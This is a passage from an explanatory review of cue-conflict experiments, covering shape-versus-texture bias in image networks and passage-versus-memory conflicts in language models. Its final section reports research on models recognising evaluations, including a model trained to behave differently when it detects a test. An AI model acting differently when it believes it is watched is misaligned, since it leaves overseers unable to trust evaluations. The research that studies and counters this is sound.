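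Everyday speech also provides context that isolated syllables lack. Someone who hears "the gray mouse ate the..." can guess the next word with little help from the speaker's lips. Tiippana (2023) reports in *Advances in Understanding the Phenomena and Processing in Audiovisual Speech Perception* that more studies now use words and sentences, and that only two articles in the special issue she introduced dealt with the McGurk effect.

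Because of these differences, the dispute gives only limited reason to doubt tests that use small conflicts in other tasks. In Ernst and Banks's study, for example, observers did not notice the conflict, and the weights they gave each sense matched predictions from single-sense trials. A listener's McGurk rate, by contrast, does not reliably predict how much that listener gains from seeing a face.

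## Images that set shape against texture in neural networks

Researchers have also used cue conflicts to study convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognise objects from labelled photographs. Each layer combines information from small neighbouring regions of the previous layer. Many researchers assumed that the early layers detect edges, later ones join the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last ones recognise whole shapes. But a network could also recognise a cat by its fur. Ordinary photographs can't show which cue a network uses, because a picture of a cat usually includes both the outline and the fur.

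Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. CNNs are convolutional networks, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### How the test works

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was typically a patch of skin or fur. Bottles have no obvious texture, so the "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only the pictures that all four networks in the experiment labeled correctly.

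They combined the pictures by style transfer, which uses a trained network to take two measurements of a picture. One records which visual features appear at each place, and the other records which features tend to occur together, wherever they are. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its first measurement matches that of the cat picture and its second matches that of the elephant skin. They made five pictures for each pairing of a shape category and a texture category, for a total of 1,280, of which 1,200 had a shape and texture from different categories.

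Ten people saw each picture briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons to say what it showed. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues grouped the 1,000 ImageNet labels into the same 16 categories. The resulting score, called shape bias, leaves out every answer that matches neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network names the shape in 200 pictures, the texture in 600 and something else in 400, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25 percent. People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent. Among the networks, which were standard at the time, AlexNet scored 42.9 percent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2.

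Geirhos and colleagues had first tried black silhouettes and line drawings, which keep an object's shape but remove its texture. Networks were much worse than people at recognising these. But the networks had been trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers preferred stylized pictures because they expected the image statistics to be closer to those of photographs.

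### The case for the test

A network that recognises cats by their outlines and one that recognises them by their fur may do equally well on photographs, but they should classify an image of a cat with elephant skin differently. People can take the same test, with the same pictures and categories, so researchers can compare their answers directly with the networks' answers.

Geirhos and colleagues checked that the score depends on what a network has learned. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. Its shape bias was 81 percent, compared with 22 percent for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. They made the training and test pictures with different style-transfer methods, so the network could not have succeeded just by learning the quirks of the test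 pictures. It also classified images more accurately under most other distortions, such as added noise, although it had not been trained on them.

There was separate evidence that texture could be enough to recognise photographs. A BagNet is a convolutional network that can use only small patches of a picture and cannot relate distant patches to each other. One version was limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of a cat, but its five best guesses included the correct label for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested it on the repainted photographs, the figure was only 10 percent. An ordinary network might still use outlines, but it could do well on ImageNet without them.

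### What the ratio leaves out

The formula does not reflect how often a network recognises either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a network that recognises the shape in 8 percent of pictures and the texture in 2 percent with one that recognises them in 80 and 20 percent. The table adds an invented third network, before and after it becomes worse at recognising textures.

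| Network | Names the shape | Names the texture | Names neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 2% | 90% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Third, before | 20% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Third, after | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% |

The first network fails on nine out of ten pictures but has the same shape-bias score as the second. The third network's shape bias doubles, although it recognises no more shapes than before.

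Neural networks often name neither the shape nor the texture in a conflict picture. Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks on the standard conflict pictures and let them choose among all 1,000 labels. On average, the networks named the shape in about 4 percent of pictures and the texture in 21 percent, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. The average includes three BagNets, which can hardly use shape, but even without them most answers would probably have matched neither. When the researchers restricted the labels as in the original test, the figures rose to 20 percent for shape and 30 percent for texture.

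Kim and colleagues object to this restriction because it can change a network's answer. If the network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list turns a wrong answer into a shape answer. But people in the original experiment also had only 16 choices, so giving the networks 1,000 would make the comparison less equal. The restriction also doesn't explain ResNet-50's low score, since its shape bias was 19 percent with all the labels and 22 percent with the restricted set.

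Some real networks resemble the third network in the table. Adversarial training uses images whose pixels have been changed slightly to mislead the network. One ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training had a shape bias of 74 percent, compared with 22 percent for the ordinary version. But it scored only 0.43 on Kim and colleagues' measure of how well a network recognises shapes, where 1 is perfect, while the ordinary version scored 0.56. Storing networks' numbers with less and less precision, which saves memory, also raised their shape bias but made them worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

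### Do shape and texture compete on equal terms?

Another problem is that style transfer covers the whole picture. If a cat fills 40 percent of the frame, the other 60 percent shows only elephant skin. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested how much this matters by gradually fading the background to white. They borrowed their method from research in which children learn a name for one object and then choose which of two others has the same name. They compared each conflict picture with one that had the same shape and one that had the same texture, and checked which the network represented as more similar to it. Every trial counted, and a network choosing at random would pick the shape match 50 percent of the time.

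With the original background, ResNet-50 chose the shape match on only 2 percent of trials. With a white background, it did so slightly more than half the time. Several other networks, including two vision transformers, reached 70 to 80 percent. The networks trained on labels showed a similar pattern under the original scoring method, so the result did not depend on the new one.

Some of the increase might have come from overlap between pictures, since the matching shapes were in exactly the same place. Even an untrained ResNet-50 strongly preferred the matching shapes. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and every network still chose shape more often than texture. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, however, the preference was weaker, and some networks preferred texture when the objects were large.

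ResNet-50's strong preference for texture depends heavily on the background, and it isn't obvious which background is fairer. A white background makes an outline unusually easy to find, and real objects seldom appear against one, but the texture of a real elephant also stops at its edge. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture bias when they filled silhouettes with textures, but they thought those results were harder to interpret because the filled silhouettes did not separate shape from texture as clearly.

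Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture cue is also impure, because it often includes colour and small shapes. For example, a plane covered in "clock texture" has clock faces all over it, so a network that answers "clock" may have recognised the shape of a clock.

Burgert and colleagues suspect that the response icons also encouraged people to answer by shape, because the icons were silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues had given neutral instructions, and in a separate experiment they told people to ignore shape and report the texture. People still often reported the shape, and Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that shape is hard to ignore.

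Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict pictures. People named the shape correctly 78 percent of the time but the texture only 42 percent. They also agreed poorly about the textures, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shapes. Some people in the original experiment may therefore have answered by shape because they couldn't tell what the texture was. If so, 95.9 percent overestimates how strongly people prefer shape when both cues are clear.

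### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that when shape and texture conflict, a network may follow texture because it is more conspicuous, not because the network needs it to recognise ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy the network lost, a method they call suppression.

They used 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid leaves pieces about 75 pixels wide, large enough to contain an animal's head, so it mainly disrupts the overall arrangement, or global shape. A 6 by 6 grid leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide, which breaks up local shapes such as ears and wheels. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Twenty people took the same test, with written category names instead of icons.

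The table shows what share of the accuracy on the original photographs remained after each change. CLIP is a network that learned to match pictures with captions.

| Observer | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
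| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Smoothing the images reduced the basic ResNet50's performance only a little, while shuffling pieces of them reduced it a lot. A network that relied mainly on texture should have shown the opposite pattern, because smoothing reduces texture but small pieces of a cat still show fur. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mostly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance.

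However, shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing at nearly the same setting left about 52 percent of the texture, while shuffling in a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18 percent of the shape. We don't know how the network would have done if it had lost as much texture as shape. The choice of pictures and categories may also have helped the network. Most of the pictures were photographs that a ResNet50 had labelled with great confidence, and the network only had to sort them into 16 broad categories. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept an average of 62 percent of its accuracy after smoothing and 24 percent after shuffling. Texture therefore mattered more when the network had to make finer distinctions, although local shape still mattered most in 88 percent of classes.

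Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of small bottles as texture, while Burgert and colleagues would call each bottle a local shape. A network that relies on small, distinctive details would therefore seem texture-biased in the first group's test and reliant on local shape in the second's.

Despite their opposing titles, the two papers also agree that training data affect which cues a network uses. Geirhos and colleagues had attributed the texture bias to ImageNet, since the same type of network learned to use shape from repainted photographs. Burgert and colleagues likewise reject the idea that convolutional networks have a built-in texture bias. They found that networks that classified satellite images relied more on texture than those that classified everyday photographs, and networks that classified medical images relied more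 on colour.

### Are shuffled and smoothed pictures any more natural?

Geirhos and colleagues rejected sketches because networks might fail on unfamiliar pictures regardless of which cue they normally use. The same objection applies to suppressing a cue, for example by shuffling squares of a photograph to disrupt shape. A network that has never seen such a picture may fail for reasons unrelated to shape.

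Burgert and colleagues partly tested this by drawing the edges of the shuffled squares over an intact photograph. The table shows how well three networks did.

| Network | 4 by 4, lines only | 4 by 4, shuffled | 8 by 8, lines only | 8 by 8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

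Adding the lines of an 8 by 8 grid, without moving any part of the object, reduced the basic ResNet50's accuracy by almost half. The lines disrupt shape a little by interrupting some contours, but much of the loss probably comes from the unfamiliar grid. Shuffling reduced accuracy much more than the lines did, especially for ConvNeXtV2, so the grid cannot explain the whole effect. Still, the 28 percent in the main experiment, which used a 6 by 6 grid, is not a pure measure of reliance on local shape.

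Differences between networks are also hard to interpret because some are trained on altered pictures. Modern training often includes photographs with rectangles erased or replaced, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge may prepare a network for shuffled squares. But the modern ResNet50 handled the lines of an 8 by 8 grid no better than the basic one did, so familiarity with sharp edges does not seem to be the main reason it did better on shuffled pictures.

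Similarly, failing on blurred images doesn't prove that a network relies on texture, even though blurring removes fine texture. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81 percent, yet it was more vulnerable to blur than the ordinary version. They suggest that it had learned to rely on sharp edges, which are abundant in paintings.

### Showing each cue alone

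Kim and colleagues instead showed shape and texture in separate pictures. For shape, they drew an object's contours in white on black. For texture, they rearranged patches from inside the object. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by surface, such as strawberries, and collected 300 pictures of each. A network ranks all 1,000 labels and scores 1 if the right one comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. The average score over many pictures measures how well the network recognises each cue.

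The basic ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it did about equally well with either cue, even though its shape bias on the conflict pictures was only 22 percent. Kim and colleagues measured what the network can recognise from one cue alone, while the conflict pictures test which cue it follows when both are present. A network could therefore be equally good at using both cues and still follow texture whenever they disagree.

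White contours on black also resemble the sketches that Geirhos and colleagues rejected as unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues reply that convolutional networks recognised 46 percent of their shapes and 63 percent of their textures, far more than in the conflict pictures. These rates are reassuring, though they partly reflect the choice of distinctive classes. Kim and colleagues validated the test by checking whether training methods that should encourage the use of shape raised shape scores relative to texture scores. With less distinctive classes, the expected increases were no longer statistically significant. The check also depends on researchers already knowing what each training method does, which is one of the things such a test is meant to find out.

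### The same pieces in two arrangements

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measured networks' use of overall shape without a cue conflict in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used a diffusion model to make sets of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because both images contain the same pieces, a network can't use the pieces' texture to distinguish the two animals. They made 72 such pairs from nine kinds of animal, and a network scored a point only if it named both animals in a pair correctly. Random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

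ResNet-50 solved 17 percent of the pairs. SigLIP, a transformer trained on pictures and text, solved 78 percent, close to the human level. Another transformer with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but trained only on labels, solved 24 percent. BagNets solved between 1 and 6 percent, so a network can't do well from small details where the pieces meet alone.

Doshi and colleagues then compared these scores with shape bias. Training on repainted photographs, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer all raised shape bias substantially but hardly changed the anagram scores. These methods may raise shape bias mainly by making networks rely less on texture. The researchers also found that the parts of a picture that influenced the network trained on repainted photographs were often small, richly textured fragments instead of the whole object.

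Doshi and colleagues still call shape bias a useful but incomplete measure. Across 86 networks, it correlated with the anagram score at 0.64 and with resistance to noise at 0.62. The anagram score predicted resistance to noise better, at 0.81.

Anagrams are also unfamiliar pictures. The diffusion model made them look like paintings, in black paint on a grey background, so a network might fail on them because it recognises paintings poorly. Doshi and colleagues also compared how networks represent the pictures. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces remained more alike than two wolves made from different pieces, right up to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a transformer that did as well as SigLIP, the two wolves became more alike in the later layers. Unfamiliarity with paintings alone would not obviously produce this difference. The difference supports Geirhos and colleagues'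 view that ResNet-50 depends heavily on local detail, but not their assumption that a network with a higher shape bias recognises whole shapes better.

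## How far the human findings apply to neural networks

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that no one has shown that neural networks recognise objects as people do, so the findings about human cue conflicts may not apply to them directly. Networks often predict people's errors and the responses of visual neurons better than other models do, but a good prediction does not show that two systems work alike. For example, a digital clock can predict exactly what a mechanical clock will show, although it has no gears.

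Bowers and colleagues also object to how researchers score these predictions. The Brain-Score benchmark rates networks by how closely they match the brains and behaviour of people and monkeys. Some of its data come from an experiment in which Geirhos's group altered pictures, for example by replacing photographs with line drawings. Brain-Score averages the results, so the score doesn't show which alterations affected people and networks differently. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that change one property at a time to test a hypothesis, as Rust and Movshon did for neurons.

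The published replies also resemble the older dispute over natural stimuli. Summerfield and Thompson (2023) agree that networks often miss what psychologists have discovered about perception. They propose designing stimuli and tasks closer to the problems vision evolved to solve, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) proposes changes to training. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) argues that a successful model should explain both controlled experiments and observational data.

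*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) rejects the assumption that more capable networks are better models of biology. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) argues that data support a claim of similarity only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. Some controlled tests do find similarities. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, for example, people and networks responded the same way to changes in stimulus energy. But the paper acknowledges that the stimulus itself may explain the match, without any shared mechanism.

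Applying a finding about people to a neural network requires a separate justification. Some findings follow from the logic of the measurement, so they hold for any system that gives answers. Others depend on what people have learned about the world or on how noisy their senses are.

### Problems that any observer would cause

An image classifier usually outputs only the label with the highest score. Suppose two networks add up the evidence from shape and texture, and both are given an image of a cat with elephant skin.

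| Evidence from shape | Evidence from texture | Answer | Texture strength at which the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | elephant | 82% |
| 5% | 95% | elephant | 5% |

If the networks respond like this to every picture, both have a shape bias of zero, although the first relies on shape almost as much as on texture. Fading the texture reveals the difference. If the evidence from texture falls in proportion to the texture's strength, the first network switches to "cat" below about 82 percent of full strength (45/55), and the second only below about 5 percent (5/95). An experimenter who fades the texture is looking for the point where the two cues balance, much as Ernst and Banks did when they varied the consistent bar.

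This could explain why the basic ResNet-50 recognised shape and texture about equally well when Kim and colleagues showed them separately, yet usually followed texture when the two conflicted. As with people, a choice under strong conflict may not show how much each cue contributes when the cues agree. Even the balance point is only a rough guide to those contributions, because a real network may not simply add the evidence from each cue.

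Editing a picture can also add an unintended cue. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) found one in their own display, as they report in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. Each picture showed a figure made of three to nine straight lines, either closed or with a gap, surrounded by loose lines as distractors. People identified the closed figure 88 percent of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures was 99.95 percent accurate, so it seemed to have learned what a closed figure is.

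Funke and colleagues then trained a BagNet that used only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small for it to follow a line around the figure. It still scored nearly 90 percent. The distractors all had long lines, so a short line with a free end could only belong to an open figure. Like the flatness of a computer screen, this clue was unintended. The ResNet-50 apparently did not depend on it, because it still did well when some distractors had short lines. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or width, whereas people did as well with white lines as with black ones.

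Experimenters can also be wrong about what an observer recognises. Shimon Ullman's group cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The share of people who named it correctly fell by 0.71 between the smallest recognisable version and the largest unrecognisable one. For computer programs tested on the same versions, the drop was only 0.14. The group concluded that people use features that the programs lack.

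But a program shows no drop if it recognises both versions or neither. Funke and colleagues therefore repeated the search using a BagNet to choose the versions, and the network's confidence in the right answer fell by 0.99. Some drop was inevitable because the search stopped where confidence fell below one half, but the same was true of the search with people. By the same reasoning, a conflict picture tests a preference between cues only if the observer can recognise each of them. Most of the networks' answers to the standard conflict pictures named neither the shape nor the texture, so they revealed little about preference.

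### Differences that come from experience

People discount a distant flash when they locate a sound because lights and sounds often have different sources. An ordinary image classifier's training doesn't favour attributing an outline and a skin to different sources. In almost every photograph of a cat in its training data, the outline and the fur belong to the same animal, and the label names one object. We therefore can't assume that, as in Körding and colleagues' experiment, a cue will lose influence as the conflict grows. It might, since networks are nonlinear, but an experimenter would have to measure that. A network trained to label every object in crowded scenes might learn to separate sources.

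The usual defence of small conflicts also needs revision for neural networks. A 3 mm conflict between vision and touch seemed safe because noise in the senses often causes disagreements of that size. Most image classifiers have no such noise and always give the same answer for the same picture. It is better to compare the size of a conflict with how much the cues disagree in the training pictures.

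Researchers can often check how well a cue predicts a label in a network's training data, which they can't do for a person's lifetime of seeing. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 pictures with grey, wrinkled skin, and 950 of them have the label "elephant". The skin then predicts the label 95 percent of the time, which is close to what Brunswik meant by the ecological validity of a cue. Developers keep the training data of many commercial models private, so this check works mainly for open collections such as ImageNet.

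Networks also allow far more thorough tests. An experimenter could combine 1,000 pairs of pictures at 100 strengths of texture and place each result on ten backgrounds. Those million trials would give a separate influence curve for each pair on each background. An ordinary classifier with fixed parameters can't learn from early trials, so Brunswik's worry that a long series of improbable displays might change how observers respond doesn't apply to it.

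Retraining can show whether a failure comes from a network's design or from its experience. In one set of experiments, small networks struggled to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same, even with a million training pictures. The researchers suggested that such judgements probably need feedback connections like those in the brain. Funke and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, on 28,000 pictures, and it succeeded. When trained on only 1,000 pictures, it did worse on these problems than on problems about position. Funke and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the network differs from people, because people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the task.

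Experience can matter just as much for generalisation. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes an experiment in which artificial agents learned the same language in different settings and were then tested on new combinations of words. Agents that learned in an interactive three-dimensional world understood all the new combinations and did much better than agents that learned from images alone. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) attributes a network's success with three-dimensional shape to learning from several views. The experiments on shape and texture showed that training also affects which cues a network follows.

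### Conflicts in text

Experimenters can also use text to test whether realism matters, because they can present the same conflict crudely or convincingly. A language model that answers a question from a passage may also have learned the answer in training. When the passage agrees with what the model learned, its answer does not show which source it used.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made them disagree by swapping names. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage. One edited passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". They summarised the results as a memorization ratio:

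memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

Like shape bias, this ratio leaves out all other answers, which were common in the experiment. Many of those that Longpre and colleagues examined did not appear in the passage.

Some of the disturbance came from the editing itself. Longpre and colleagues replaced names with other names for the same thing, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", which created no conflict. The model still gave some other answer at least 15 percent of the time, although strict scoring counted some acceptable variants as wrong. This control serves the same purpose as drawing grid lines over an intact photograph.

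The ratio was also easy to change. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. Accuracy on unedited news questions rose from 21.4 to 25.8 percent. So the artificial conflicts had taught the model to rely more on the passage, which also helped it with natural text.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that when swapping names in a passage didn't change a model's answer, it was because the edited passage made little sense. One of their examples describes London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", perhaps partly because the mention of the monument still fit the original answer.

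To make better conflicts, Xie and colleagues asked a model a question and had it write a passage supporting its answer. They then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting a different answer. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer, and they dropped questions on which the model changed its answer when given its own passage. This left 7,947 questions about people, places and other named things for ChatGPT and 9,544 for GPT-4.

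The models mostly kept their original answers after the crude swaps but changed them to match the coherent passages. The table shows their memorization ratios when the options were the two answers and "uncertain".

| Passages supplied | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against the model's answer | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| One for and one against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Two for and two against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |

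The same models would appear resistant to opposing passages in one experiment and easily swayed by them in the other. The ratio also rose when the researchers doubled the number of coherent passages on both sides, so it did not measure a fixed weight for memory. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33 percent when the passage supporting its answer came first and 83 percent when the opposing passage did, while GPT-4's hardly changed with the order.

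This is good evidence that a crude edit can give the wrong impression, since Xie and colleagues tried both methods on the same models. It is weaker evidence for using natural text, because the coherent passages were also artificial, and many were false. One gave the capital of the Kingdom of France as Néma. The coherent passages may have worked better than swaps because they removed leftover clues such as the monument, and a careful experimenter could remove those clues without making the text more natural.

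### Passages from real searches

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treated Xie and colleagues' passages as an example of artificial text. They collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and searched the web for evidence, producing 5,490 claim-passage pairs. Two people judged whether each passage supported or refuted its claim. About half the passages took no clear side or had too little information to settle the claim, and the artificial collections leave out such passages.

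Real passages also contradicted the models less often. The answers Llama 3.1 8B gave without a passage conflicted with 97 percent of the supporting passages in CounterFact, a collection made by filling in templates, and with 58 percent of those from real searches. Conflicts were still common at 58 percent, although Hagström and colleagues describe them as rare in real text. That figure leaves out the many passages with no clear stance. Fact-checkers also choose disputed claims, so ordinary searches may produce fewer conflicts.

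To measure how far a passage changed a model's answer, the researchers compared the change in each probability with the largest change possible. Suppose a model initially gives "true" a probability of 0.6, "false" 0.2 and "none" 0.2. After reading a passage that refutes the claim, it gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. "False" has risen by half of the 0.8 available, and the other two have each fallen by half, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means the model's probabilities moved away from what the passage supports.

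With both artificial collections, Llama 3.1 8B and an older model, Pythia 6.9B, followed supporting passages much more than refuting ones, and their scores for refuting passages were often negative. With real passages, negative scores were rare, and the models followed supporting passages less closely. An experimenter who used only artificial text would therefore have overestimated both tendencies. But the collections differ in topic, length and style as well as realism, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

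Some findings from artificial text held up. Earlier experiments had suggested that whether a passage cites outside sources has little effect on models, and Hagström and colleagues found the same with real passages. Other experiments had found that passages closely resembling the question influence models more. In Xie and colleagues' collection, supporting passages with more overlap in wording had greater influence, but similarity had little relation to influence in the collection of real passages.

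Natural conflicts in text may also involve two sources. *Who's Who* (2024) uses Wikipedia passages about people or things that share a name. If two articles give different birthdays for a John Smith, both may be right, and a good answer gives both dates. This resembles a sound and a light that come from different places. The training data of language models probably includes many such cases, so their training favors separating the sources more than an image classifier's does.

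But editing a passage does not always change a model's answer. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers edited passages so that they no longer supported an answer. The models mostly still gave the answer that the passage seemed to offer. An experimenter would be wrong to count these answers as trust in the passage, since it no longer supported them.

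All these percentages come from models several generations old, including the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and should not be applied to current models. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that a model's response to a conflict depends on what knowledge the task requires, much as people in virtual reality weighted cues differently for distance and direction.

### Models that recognise a test

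A language model that recognises a test is the nearest counterpart to a listener who treats a flash as a hint. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that this can bias results in either direction, because a model may behave well when it detects a test, or badly when it detects that its actions have no real consequences. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That does not show that the models act on the difference, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) rejects the idea that recognising tests is a single ability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their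 behaviour, but it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A passage that calls London the capital of the USA could give a test away, so realistic conflicts have an advantage with language models that they do not have with ordinary image classifiers. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity to counter the effects of recognising a test, an option they lack with human listeners. In one experiment, they trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.
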